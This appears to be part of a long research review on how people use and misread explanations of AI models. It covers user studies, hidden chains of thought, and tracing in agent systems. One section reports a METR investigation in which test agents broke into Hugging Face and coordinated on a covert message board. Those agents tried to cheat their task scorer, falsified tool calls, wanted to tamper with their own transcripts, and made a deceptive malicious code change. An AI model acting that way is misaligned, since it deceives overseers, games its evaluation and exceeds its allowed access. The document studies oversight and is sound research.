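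Highlighting only the answer worked as well as the best of these explanations. The type of highlighting had no significant effect on satisfaction or trust. Participants found integrated gradients less helpful than human highlights or the highlighted answer, and took longer when they used integrated gradients.

One of the wrong answers shows why highlights may not expose an error. The question was which title Genghis Khan received after his death. The passage gives it as Khagan, but BERT answered "founder of the Yuan dynasty", a phrase that appears near "posthumously". The highlights marked "posthumously declared" and other words close to the wrong answer. They may correctly show what influenced BERT, but a hurried reader could take them as support for its answer.

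Pafla, Larson and Hancock also compared written explanations, including some by ChatGPT, with sentences copied from the source text. The copied sentences worked as well as the explanations. The researchers gave ChatGPT the text, the question and BERT's answer, and asked it to explain why the answer was correct. It had no information about BERT's calculation, so its explanations could justify the answer but not report how BERT had found it.

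The experiment had nine conditions, some with as few as 15 people, so it could detect only large differences. Other evidence is consistent with its results. Pafla, Larson and Hancock cite a review that found only nine suitable studies among hundreds and no significant improvement in people's decisions when explanations accompanied AI advice. Warren and colleagues cite earlier fact-checking experiments in which highlighted words did little to help people judge claims and could lead them to accept wrong advice. None of this evidence shows how readers would use highlights when a current model writes a long answer that isn't a phrase in the prompt.

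### How one explanation can help and mislead

These results are compatible because they concern different outcomes, and a single explanation can improve predictions, give a false impression of the model's process and increase overreliance. For example, Gemma might explain its randomNum error by writing that upper limits are usually excluded. A developer could use this sentence to predict correctly that the names upper and lower will also cause the error, but might wrongly take it as a report of a step Gemma carried out. A user who can't program might accept the wrong range more readily because it comes with a reason.

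The second of these effects seems to be common. Before the experiment with Theta, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT to answer questions. Nine thought its responses were at least partly faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. Some got this impression from the links to sources, and others from the step-by-step layout of the mathematics. Three participants who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected this view. One said that training had taught ChatGPT to produce text that looks like an explanation because people find such text useful.

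A good result on one outcome is therefore weak evidence about another. Hong and Roth's students might have accepted wrong answers more often after reading the explanations that slightly improved their predictions, but nobody asked them whether the answers were right. Theta's users might have become better or worse at predicting its next answer. To find out, researchers would have to measure these outcomes with the same people and explanations.

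People also investigated less for themselves when they had an explanation, which makes sense if the explanation quotes the passage that settles the matter. In the fact-checking experiment, 83% of the people without an explanation opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with one. Theta's users could write a follow-up question, although they never received a reply. When Theta gave a wrong answer without sources, 65.3% wrote a question if there was no explanation and 27.6% if there was one. When a right answer came with an explanation, 28.2% wrote a question, so people given explanations were no more likely to keep asking when Theta was wrong.

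## Interviews and surveys on where people get stuck

Interviews and workshops can show how readers of an explanation come to make mistakes, because participants talk through their reasoning and choose what to look at next. Controlled experiments measure how often readers make mistakes but seldom show how those mistakes happen. Most of the studies below used small groups of volunteers, so they are good evidence that a difficulty exists but can't reliably show how common it is.

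### Answers the explanation doesn't contain

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card in the past and had no training in machine learning. Each participant saw the case of "Alex", who wanted a higher card limit. A small neural network had given Alex a score of 31 for how likely he was to get it, based on six factors such as his rate of on-time payments. The participants studied three explanations of this score, one at a time:

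- An importance chart, calculated with SHAP, shows how far each factor raised or lowered Alex's score.
- A counterfactual lists the smallest set of changes that would get Alex a better result.
- An ICE chart (short for individual conditional expectation) has a curve for each factor, showing how Alex's score would change if that factor varied and the others stayed fixed.

The researchers asked participants the same four questions about each explanation and told them to use only the information in front of them. No explanation contained enough information to answer all four. The table shows how many of the nine participants drew a conclusion that the explanation didn't support.

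| Question about Alex | Importance chart | Counterfactual | ICE chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which three factors had the biggest impact? | supported | 7 | 9 |
| Did this factor help or hurt his score? | supported | 4 | 6 |
| Would a higher value raise or lower his score? | 4 | 1 | supported |
| What could he change to score 50? | 3 | supported | supported |

Participants generally read information correctly when the explanation provided it, but they rarely noticed when it was missing. Instead, they made an assumption about how the explanation worked and reasoned from that. For example, one participant saw that on-time payments had the steepest ICE curve and concluded that these payments had affected Alex's score the most.

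The steepness of the curves doesn't show which factor affected Alex's score more. Suppose each extra percentage point of on-time payments adds 2 points to the score, and each extra month of credit history adds half a point, so the curve for payments is steeper. If Alex's payment rate is 1 percentage point below average and his credit history is 20 months shorter than average, his payment rate lowers his score by 2 points and his short history lowers it by 10.

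Four participants made a different mistake with the importance chart. They assumed that if a factor had lowered Alex's score, increasing it would raise the score. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows why this inference is unreliable.

Asking people a question suggests that it has an answer, so the interview may have encouraged guessing. That can't be the whole reason, because in a later trial with 316 participants, people who saw only the explanation still mostly guessed, even though they could choose "cannot tell".

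The table is better evidence that people make these mistakes than of how many people make them. Even if the nine people were a random sample, a mistake that all nine made could have a true rate as low as about 72%, since at that rate there is about a 5% chance that all nine would make it. Nine random interviews would also have a 13% chance of missing a mistake that one person in five makes. Xuan and colleagues stopped recruiting because the later interviews showed no new patterns, but people who answer a flyer on social media may resemble one another.

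### Explanatory scope and the illusion of depth

The method that produces an explanation determines its explanatory scope, the set of questions it can be used to answer. An ICE chart is made by changing one factor at a time, so it can be used to answer questions about such changes. A question about the importance of Alex's current values requires comparing him with an average applicant, but the chart doesn't include that comparison, and readers can't tell from the chart that it is missing.

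Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", adapting a software engineering term for programming tools that hide details their users sometimes need to know. A narrow scope alone doesn't make an explanation leaky. The ICE chart is adequate for someone who asks what would happen if Alex paid more bills on time, but someone who asks a question outside its scope needs to know how the chart works to realise that the question is out of scope.

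A related problem is what psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how something works in more detail than they do. Many people feel they know how a zip works until someone asks them to explain it. Xuan and colleagues cite Chromik and colleagues, who used this idea to argue that simple explanations of single predictions lead people to overestimate how well they understand a model. The interviews fit that argument but don't test it, since that would require comparing how well people thought they understood a model with how well they did.

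The network in these interviews has six inputs with familiar names and produces one number. It is far simpler than a language model, so the percentages of people who made each mistake can't be applied to one. People probably make the same mistake with language models, though, since one of Hong and Roth's students likewise read a view about police work into GPT-4's explanation about mail carriers.

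A written explanation may make the problem worse. A chart's axes and labels limit what it can mean, while a paragraph about why a model gave an answer seems open to any question. The user can also ask the model, which will usually write a fluent reply whether or not it has any basis for one. That reply hides the gap without the user having to invent anything.

People can also apply an explanation to cases it doesn't cover. All nine participants in Xuan and colleagues' study assumed that Alex's ICE curves would also apply to other applicants. A reader might similarly assume that the randomNum result describes how Gemma processes code in general.

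### More explanations, same mistake

If people go wrong because information is missing, supplying it should help. Xuan and colleagues tried this by asking the same four questions again with all three explanations on one screen. Together, the explanations contained the answers to all four questions.

Participants tended to choose the explanation they found most intuitive and use it for everything. One worked out the order of importance from the ICE curves and, when the importance chart seemed to agree, took this as proof that the curves showed importance. Another couldn't make sense of the importance chart and relied on the curves even for questions that only the chart could answer.

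In the last stage, each participant chose one explanation and asked a chat system questions about it. The system used a language model to interpret the question, ran a suitable explanation method on the network and showed the result. This made the right information easy to get, but often didn't correct participants' misreadings. One participant had assumed that the factors in the counterfactual were the most important ones, and still thought so after reading about feature importance. Another was confused when the feature-importance ranking for all applicants differed from the one for Alex. Both rankings could be right, because one covered all applicants and the other only Alex, but the system didn't explain that.

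The order of the stages may have contributed to this result. Participants had already given their answers aloud and justified them before they saw the combined screen, which could have made them reluctant to change their minds. No comparison group started with all three explanations. The interviews are therefore evidence that extra explanations can fail to correct a mistake, but weaker evidence that they would fail to prevent one.

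Xuan and colleagues link the result to research on how students give up misconceptions. A student who learns the correct account often keeps the old one as well, unless a teacher points out that the two conflict and explains why the old one is wrong. By this reasoning, users of an exploration tool need to learn that the ICE curve can't show importance before they see a chart that can.

### From a question to an experiment

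People may not know how to use a tool to answer their question, even when the question is within the tool's scope. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students with no background in machine-learning research. The students learned to use the logit lens, which lists the tokens each layer's activation most favours, and then investigated a question of their own with Llama-3.1-8B. Nine of the ten who completed the work found signs of interesting behaviour.

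One student wanted to know whether gender stereotypes appear in the model's middle layers, and wrote this prompt:

```
man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:
```

The token "steward" ranked highly in several layers before the model predicted "co", presumably the start of "copilot". This looks like evidence of a stereotype, particularly if "steward" was the start of "stewardess". The student was still unsure how to draw firm conclusions about the model's general behaviour.

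That doubt was justified, because "steward" could have appeared either because the prompt pairs men with women or only because stewards and pilots both work on planes. A researcher might reverse every pair, starting the prompt with "woman: man", and see whether "steward" still ranks highly. They would then decide which tokens count as a stereotype and repeat the comparison with other occupations. Testing 20 occupations with two versions of each prompt would take 40 runs.

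The logit lens normally displays each run as a heatmap, a grid with one cell for each layer and token. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so a 15-token prompt fills 480 cells and 40 such prompts fill 19,200. Researchers avoid reading all of these by choosing one number in advance to take from each run, such as the highest rank that "steward" reaches. One student in the workshop generated more graphs than they could look at by varying a prompt, and asked for a way to manage the results separately from running the technique. Only one person reported this problem, but anyone who tries to generalise will probably soon have it too, because each prompt adds hundreds of cells. Heatmaps also suited this group poorly, since 10 of the 13 had little or no familiarity with them.

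Writing a suitable prompt takes skill. The logit lens works best when the next token is easy to predict. If a prompt ends with a complete sentence, the model will probably produce a punctuation mark, and if the answer spans several tokens, the lens shows only a fragment of it. One student looked for signs of rhyme in a "roses are red" poem. With the first version of the prompt, the model predicted a common word that didn't rhyme, and the intended contrast appeared only after the prompt was revised.

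Lincroft and colleagues conclude that designing experiments was the main barrier, rather than understanding the technique. The students could pose questions and write single prompts fairly easily. But they also had to run Python functions in a programming notebook, and it's hard to tell how much of the difficulty came from that. A later group of ten students used a graphical interface instead. Two of them lost confidence in the interface when a software fault produced misleading output for prompts that ended with a space. Beginners can't easily recognise such faults. When an intervention leaves the answer unchanged, a researcher learns something about where the model holds the information, but a beginner may just as easily suspect a bad prompt or a broken tool.

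The first group did notice one important limit without help. Several students asked for a way to test whether the model used the information the logit lens displayed, which is the purpose of activation patching. They were more aware of their tool's limits than the people who read about Alex's credit score. Philosophers may be unusually quick to question what follows from evidence, so other beginners might not have asked.

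### Expecting a chat assistant

The students also had in mind a chat assistant, which shows only its finished reply. They were surprised that the language model they were inspecting predicts the next token at every position in the prompt, even where the next token is already there. An unplanned discussion of this took up much of the session.

Several participants doubted that the technique applied to their questions, because the workshop used a base model. A base model has learned only to continue text, and companies train it further to turn it into an assistant that answers questions. The doubt was reasonable, because someone who wants to know why an assistant refused a request can't assume that a base model handles the request the same way.

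After the workshop, most students reported a broader understanding of how language models generate text. Some became more confident that they could explain the process and others less, and those whose confidence fell had been the most confident beforehand. One of them, who had a background in computer science, reported understanding "a lot less about how LLMs work". Lincroft and colleagues interpret the drop as a more realistic view of what the students knew, because the same students were making competent observations. The drop fits the idea that the illusion of explanatory depth had worn off, though lower confidence doesn't prove better understanding.

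Some students also declined to give an opinion of the technique, or said they trusted it because of conversations with the workshop's leaders. They had no way to judge the results just by looking at them.

### Comparing outputs by eye

People who build software on language models have more practice with them, but many of their methods are informal. *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (2025) studied developers whose programs contain prompts. Some looked for the cause of a problem by asking the model to explain its decision or by using a model that writes out its reasoning. Such an explanation can suggest something to try, but it may leave out what caused the answer, as the tests with planted hints show.

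The developers also wanted to know how changing a prompt had affected the output. Their software didn't support this, so they looked for differences themselves. One developer, who was working on an AI agent that uses the web, switched back and forth between the outputs from the old and new prompts.

Comparing single outputs is unreliable when the model picks tokens with some randomness. Suppose a new prompt reduces an error from 60% of responses to 30%. A developer who compares one old response with one new one will see the error disappear 42% of the time (0.6 × 0.7), see no change 46% of the time, and see the error appear 12% of the time, as if the new prompt had caused it. Sampling many responses to each prompt, as Karvonen and colleagues did, reduces this problem.

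Systems in which several AI agents pass work to one another are even harder to follow. In interviews for *XAgen* (2025), 12 people from one multinational organisation described how they tried to understand and debug such systems. They found the logs hard to use and had no reliable measure of output quality, so they relied on subject experts. Both developers and less technical staff said that nobody could interrupt a workflow after it started, and they wanted to see what each agent had contributed. Some of these complaints may be specific to that organisation's software, but the need to trace an error to one agent among several is probably more general.

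### No way to tell whether an explanation is right

People trained in data science still have trouble judging explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000. Each participant had either SHAP or a display for a type of model simple enough to read directly. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise, and participants found an average of 2.5.

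In one of the problems, the researchers had replaced the real age of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average for everyone, to imitate a common way of filling in missing data. This made the model's predictions jump at 38. Only 4 of the 11 participants noticed anything suspicious. One saw the jump and couldn't explain it, but decided that it made sense because the chart showed it so clearly. The explanation was faithful, since the model's predictions really did jump at 38, but this participant used it to justify the fault instead of finding it. Participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7.

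Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 people who worked with machine learning. About half saw charts with rearranged labels, which made the least important factors look like the most important. These people had less confidence that the model was reasonable, but few wrote down any suspicion, and they rated its readiness for use about as highly as the others did. Across the whole survey, only 18.3% rated its readiness low. Some participants trusted a tool mainly because it was popular and publicly available.

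These models worked on tables of data, not text, and the tools are now old, but a more recent survey suggests that the problem remains. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used explanation methods. Respondents could choose several answers to each question.

| Answer | Share of the 34 |
|---|---|
| Did not know how to check the quality of explanations | 44.1% |
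| Found it hard to understand the results or explain them to end users | 44.1% |
| Had trouble fitting the methods into their existing work | 38.2% |
| Checked explanations against expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| Checked them with a quantitative measure | 35.3% |
| Checked them with a user study | 11.8% |
| Did not check whether they were correct | 23.5% |
| Found the method moderately or significantly helpful | 76.5% |

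The last figure is 26 of the 34 respondents, and 15 did not know how to check quality, so at least 7 gave both answers. People who can't tell a good explanation from a bad one are poorly placed to judge whether it helped them, though these respondents may well have benefited, for example by getting an idea that they then tested in another way.

The most common way to check an explanation is to compare it with expert knowledge, but this mainly tests whether the explanation is plausible. If a model diagnoses pneumonia from the hospital's name, a doctor will accept an explanation that highlights the patient's cough and reject the faithful one, which highlights the hospital's name. The comparison is more useful for finding faults in the model, provided that people already have good reason to believe the explanation is faithful.

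The survey can show that experienced people have these difficulties, but its percentages are very uncertain. Even with a random sample of 34, a result of 44.1% would be compatible with a true figure from about 29% to 61%. This sample wasn't random. About 70% of respondents worked in universities, and Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. Most had used input attribution, while only four had used methods for studying a model's internal mechanisms, so the survey provides very little evidence about attribution graphs or sparse autoencoders.

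Interviews with people who work on language software were less favourable. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) spoke to 15 practitioners and researchers between December 2023 and September 2024. All had used methods that alter the input, such as SHAP or LIME, and 11 said their methods were not sufficient for their goals. Both results can be right, because a method can be moderately helpful without doing everything its user needs. Selection could again have affected the result, since only 14 of the 94 experts contacted expressed interest, and one more joined through a referral.

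The interviews also give some reasons for the dissatisfaction. Participants had no agreed measures or benchmarks for comparing explanations, and rarely had examples of correct ones. They considered their usual methods impractical for large language models because of the models' size and complexity. Explanations that made sense to an engineer could be unclear to a client, and an engineer without medical training struggled to interpret an explanation of a model's decision about a medical text. A single display is therefore unlikely to suit both engineers who can repair the model and people with the medical knowledge to recognise a wrong diagnosis.

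Published research offers limited help to people who struggle to choose among existing methods, because it mostly adds new ones without evidence about how anyone used them. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers on explaining AI from three major machine-learning conferences. According to the model's answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% included a study with users.

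The 11% is approximate. The researchers checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 22, a sample too small to show how accurate the model was on any one question. They also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. In a smaller check of papers from ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology, about 20% included a user study.

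## What deployed systems let users see

Researchers prepared explanations for the people in those interviews and workshops. Users of a commercial model get only what its developer returns, which for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google is at most a summary of the chain of thought. The companies' documentation describes what programmers can request when they build software on a model. People who use that software may see less, because its makers decide how much to pass on.

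### What the companies return

According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers, no setting returns Claude's raw chain of thought. Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models return a summary by default whenever they write a chain of thought. Claude 5 and later models return a summary only if the request asks for one. They still return an encrypted copy of the full text, which the customer can't read, so that Claude can continue its reasoning in the next request.

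OpenAI doesn't expose the raw text of its reasoning models either, up to and including GPT-6.2 Astra. Programmers have to request a summary, and for the latest models their organisation may first have to complete verification. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement where each reasoning step has an encrypted signature and an optional summary that may be empty. By default Gemini returns only the final output, according to Google's *Gemini が考えています*, a Japanese-language guide with examples for Gemini 3.

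Developers of open-weight models can't withhold the text in this way, because anyone can download and run the models. This let Young search the full chains of thought of 12 such models. OpenAI has also released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, and a user in the forum thread *Purpose of response.reasoning_text* notes that it gives full access to its reasoning.

| Model | Returned by default | Most that a programmer can get |
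|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's commercial reasoning models | Answer | Summary |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier | Answer and summary | Summary |
| Claude 5 and later | Answer | Summary |
| Gemini 3 | Answer | Summary |
| gpt-oss | Depends on the software running it | Full chain of thought |

Anthropic gives "preventing misuse" as its reason for returning summaries instead of the full text. The summary can also be left out so that the answer starts to arrive sooner, but this doesn't save the customer money, because Anthropic charges for the full hidden text either way. OpenAI mentions distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output, only as a reason for discarding stored reasoning when, for example, a customer switches to another family of models. Concern about distillation would also explain why OpenAI hides the text, but this is an inference.

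Users may not be able to get around the restriction by asking the model directly. Anthropic warns that several recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, might refuse to reproduce their internal reasoning in an answer. Such refusals have their own category, "reasoning_extraction". A user can presumably still ask Claude to justify an answer, but the justification would be new text rather than a copy of that reasoning.

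We can't tell from these policies whether users would be better off with the full text. Gema and colleagues found that chains of thought gave monitors little information beyond what was in the answers, so the difference between the last row of the table and the others may matter less than it seems. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that the chain of thought had become less informative for monitoring in GPT-6 Astra.

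Many chat products also link to sources, which can support an answer without showing why the model gave it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources reduced overreliance. But *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* found that even random citations raised people's trust, and that trust was lower when people checked the citations.

### What a summary can lose

The best argument for summaries is that the full reasoning can be long. OpenAI says the reasoning behind a single response can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. A chain of thought of 20,000 tokens is about 15,000 words, which takes an hour to read at 250 words a minute, and few people would spend that long on one answer.

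Some summaries are useful for checking an answer. In Anthropic's example, Claude has to find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and the summary gives the steps:

```
1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
462 = 3 × 147 + 21
147 = 7 × 21 + 0
```

The last nonzero remainder, 21, is the answer, and a reader can verify each line. OpenAI's example, which asks for the capital of France, is less informative. The answer is a six-word sentence, while the summary runs to more than 70 words, most of them about whether to keep the answer brief or add a hint of Parisian charm. The only basis it gives for the answer is that this is a well-known fact.

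Google describes its summaries as "synthesized versions of the model's raw thoughts". Anthropic's summaries are written by a different model from the one the customer chose. Anthropic says they preserve the key ideas but gives no measurement of this. If a summary doesn't mention a hint that changed the answer, a reader can't tell whether the answering model left it out of the chain of thought or the summarizing model left it out of the summary.

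Planted hints would be a good way to measure this. A tester would take the responses where the full text acknowledges the hint and count how many of their summaries also acknowledge it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could run this test on their own models, but their customers can't because they never see the full text. Outsiders could have another model summarise an open-weight model's reasoning, but that would test a different summariser from the ones the companies use.

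The losses multiply. Suppose the chain of thought acknowledges a hint in 70% of the cases where the hint changed the answer, which is close to the average in Young's test. If 80% of the summaries keep the acknowledgement and 40% of users open the summary, then 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 22%, of users whose answer the hint changed would open a summary that contains the acknowledgement. The 80% and 40% are invented, but the companies could calculate the real figures from their own records. A low opening rate wouldn't be surprising, since most of Kim and colleagues' participants never opened a link to a source.

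*Seeing the reasoning* (2026) studied reasoning as part of a product's interface. In an online experiment, 68 people checked facts with reasoning that appeared immediately, after a delay or only on demand. The reasoning was either correct or incorrect, and expressed certainty, uncertainty or neither. Correct reasoning and expressions of certainty increased people's trust and their confidence in their decisions. A summariser that plays down expressions of uncertainty could therefore make people more confident than the full text would, although the experiment didn't compare summaries with full texts.

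In the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, programmers complained that o3, an older OpenAI model, sometimes returned no summary when they had asked for one. Someone who appears to work at OpenAI replied that this was expected, particularly when the model had tools available, and that OpenAI had improved its summaries for GPT-5. A missing summary is a bigger problem when a model is using tools to act on other systems than when it is only answering a question.

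### Methods that outsiders can't use

Commercial models run on their owners' servers. Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainable AI Reloaded*, point out that the interfaces to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and similar services don't let users inspect weights or activations. Without that access, users can't compute gradients or apply any method that reads or changes a model's internal activity.

When the chain of thought is hidden, users can't run further tests that would otherwise need only a text interface. These tests cut, corrupt or paraphrase the chain of thought, then have the model continue from the edited version. Anthropic requires programmers to return the reasoning unchanged when Claude uses tools, and ignores any text they write into an empty reasoning field. OpenAI carries reasoning over from one request to the next in a form customers can't read.

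| Method | What it needs | Possible on a closed commercial model |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the prompt and sampling again | Text interface | Yes |
| Deleting words, LIME, SHAP | Text interface, with token probabilities or many samples | Yes, at a cost |
| Looking for a planted hint in the reasoning | Full chain of thought | Only in a summary |
| Cutting, corrupting or paraphrasing the reasoning | Full chain of thought and a way to replace it | No |
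| Gradients and integrated gradients | Weights | No |
| Logit lens, activation patching, sparse autoencoders, attribution graphs, decoders | Weights and activations | No |

So outsiders can still run counterfactual experiments, which did better than reading activations in the tests with AI investigators. Hidden reasoning makes these experiments more expensive. Testing ten edits takes 330 responses if each edited prompt and the original are run 30 times. At 5,000 reasoning tokens per response, the customer pays for 1.65 million tokens that only the company can read.

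Ehsan and Riedl doubt that access to a model's internals would help most people. They ask how a student using ChatGPT for homework would benefit from knowing what makes neuron 2142 activate. The objection is fair for the student, but auditors could use the same access to test a developer's claims.

They suggest explanations that don't require access to the model's internals, such as breaking a question into smaller ones whose answers the user can check more easily. For randomNum, a user might ask Gemma for the largest whole number that `Math.floor(Math.random() * 10)` can return, and then for the result of adding 2. If Gemma correctly replied 9 and 11, the user could see that the original range was wrong, but not what caused the error.

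Another suggestion, from Ehsan and Riedl, is to record what other people did with the system's advice. In their scenario, a salesman follows an AI tool's suggested price and loses the client. The tool had listed the factors behind its suggestion, but it would have helped him more to know that over 65% of his colleagues had rejected its prices. They cite a study of people in sales, cybersecurity and healthcare, which found that such records helped participants judge how far to trust an AI system.

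### One output in a long run of actions

An AI agent pursues a goal by calling a model many times and using tools between calls. In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) argue that explanation methods designed for single models fall short when several agents plan, share a memory and act on one another's results. A small early error can spread to every task that relies on it. Even if each step is 99% reliable and errors are independent, a 100-step run has only a 37% chance of being error-free (0.99^100).

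The randomNum mistake shows why explaining the last output isn't enough. Suppose one agent queries Gemma about the function and saves "returns 2 to 9" in a shared memory. Fifty steps later, another agent finds a 10 and an 11 in the program's output, treats them as corrupted data and deletes them. When prompted for a reason, it cites the note's maximum of 9. This explanation is faithful, and input attribution would support it by highlighting the note. But the names max and min caused the error fifty steps earlier, and renaming them now would change nothing because the script isn't in the second agent's prompt.

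To find the original cause, an investigator has to trace the note back to the call that produced it and then explain that call. If every step draws on two earlier results, going back six steps can lead to 64 candidates. Software can narrow the search by recording which result each step used, without access to the model's internals. Ehsan and Riedl similarly point out that in systems built from several modules, people can inspect the data going into and out of a model they can't open.

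Zhu and colleagues want developers to build in such tracing from the start, covering everything from how an agent forms its goals to how it evaluates the outcome. Their paper reviews existing systems and doesn't test this proposal.

### Searching the record of 1,200 agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had behaved and why. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes how about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and how about 700 of them joined the attack.

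The investigators could see far more than any customer can, including about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even at 1 million tokens each, reading them all at 250 words a minute would take about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

The agents had misused a store of software packages as a message board. OpenAI's copy of the relevant part contained about 20 million entries. The agents had begun their messages with "zz", and filtering for that prefix left 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. After reassembling the fragments, the investigators had about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages. OpenAI found most of the transcripts with a similar text search for agents that had used the board.

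For almost everything else, METR relied on agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed further agents. These agents sorted messages into categories, looked for patterns and selected passages for people to read. The work used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. To check that the transcripts were reasonably complete, the investigators took 100 random messages and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimate that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

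People needed help to search the analysis itself. The investigators found that the reports were long and hard to understand, and often left out the most important findings. Spot checks were difficult because a message or a line of reasoning made little sense without its context. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

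The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, said the first might have overstated the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself run roughly 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR can't rule out that it misrepresented some of the evidence on purpose.

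The counts depended on the definition, as they did in Young's tests of acknowledged hints. One search found that at least 20% of the agents had expressed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. Earlier searches used looser criteria, which also counted some other ways of tampering with the scoring, and found about 50%.

In at least 96 transcripts, the agents had falsified tool calls, so the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". All the falsifications the investigators found were small and obvious, but more skilful ones would have been harder to detect. A transcript is usually the most trustworthy evidence about a long run, but here the agents being investigated could alter parts of it.

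The investigators also could not determine whether agents had deleted messages from the board, or why so many runs ended at the same time on 12 July. Their remit did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation, including that question, could take weeks or months.

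People outside OpenAI have much less information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought, but to protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, which paraphrases the rest.

METR's main explanation of the attack is that the agents were trying to learn how the automatic scorer for their tasks worked. Many had tasks they couldn't complete as instructed and were looking for a way to cheat. The agents' messages and chains of thought support this account, but a stronger test would be to give the same model only tasks it could solve and see whether it still looked for ways to cheat. The investigators couldn't do this because about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident.

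## Trials of tools for exploring explanations

A tool for exploring explanations lets people step through an explanation, change something in the model or its input, or ask further questions. Four trials, with 1,107 participants in total, compared such tools with other tools, static material or no material. None tested whether participants could work out why a language model had given a particular answer, so each tested only part of what an exploration tool has to do.

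### One solution in four layouts

A chain of thought usually reaches its reader as a block of text, which makes a single wrong step easy to miss. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested whether a better layout would help. They asked 125 undergraduates to check ten written solutions to school arithmetic problems, each four to seven steps long. Every student saw all ten in the same format, which was one of these:

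- Plain text.
- Highlighted steps, which appeared one at a time with a colour for each quantity.
- Pseudocode, with one line for each step and the current value of each variable.
- A graph, in which boxes held the quantities and arrows stood for the operations that connected them.

The last three formats were interactive. They had buttons for moving through the solution and kept the problem and a summary of its numbers in view.

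In one problem, a bathroom is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long, and the solution has to give its area in square feet. A correct graph would lead from 60 and 120 inches to 5 and 10 feet, and from there to 50 square feet. If the solution converted 60 inches to 6 feet, the mistake would be on one short arrow instead of in the middle of a paragraph.

The students judged whether each solution was right. If they thought it was wrong, they also had to identify the faulty step.

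| Format | Judged correctly | Found the faulty step | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Pseudocode | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive formats beat plain text on both measures of accuracy. The differences in accuracy among the three could be due to chance, as could the differences in time between any two formats. The trial is therefore better evidence for the features the interactive formats shared, such as the colours and the summary, than for graphs in particular. No group had plain text with colours and a summary, so the trial can't show which feature helped. The paper also reports the same overall test statistic for accuracy, error location and time. This is very unlikely for three different measurements, so at least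 some of these statistics are probably misprints.

Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, one for each of nine types of error. The first column of figures is therefore

score = 0.9 × (share of wrong solutions rejected) + 0.1 × (share of right solutions accepted)

A student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, more than the average for any group, so a format that only made people more suspicious would have raised the score. The figures for finding the faulty step are more convincing, because suspicion alone isn't enough to identify the right step out of four to seven.

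Each student saw only one correct solution, so the trial gives very little information about how often people reject correct solutions, which would matter in normal use. Suppose people using the graph rejected 85% of wrong solutions and 20% of right ones, and the model solved 90% of problems correctly. Out of 100 solutions, they would reject 8.5 wrong ones and 18 right ones, so about two thirds of their rejections would be mistakes. Zhou and colleagues chose the uneven mix because a balanced test with all nine types of error would have needed 18 solutions, and they expected people to lose concentration over that many.

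The errors came from an existing collection in which researchers had planted one mistake in each solution. Natural mistakes may be harder to find, for instance if the model misunderstands the problem at the start and every later step is consistent with that misunderstanding.

The task was also to check a solution rather than explain a model. Language models converted each written solution into a graph, so the arrows show which numbers a step uses, not what influenced the model that wrote it. In Levy and colleagues' sprint problem, a graph of this kind would probably connect "Each sprint is 60 meters" to the earlier sentence containing that figure, which was the natural but wrong choice in their experiment. A tidier layout could make this mistake more convincing.

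### Changing a model's internal activity

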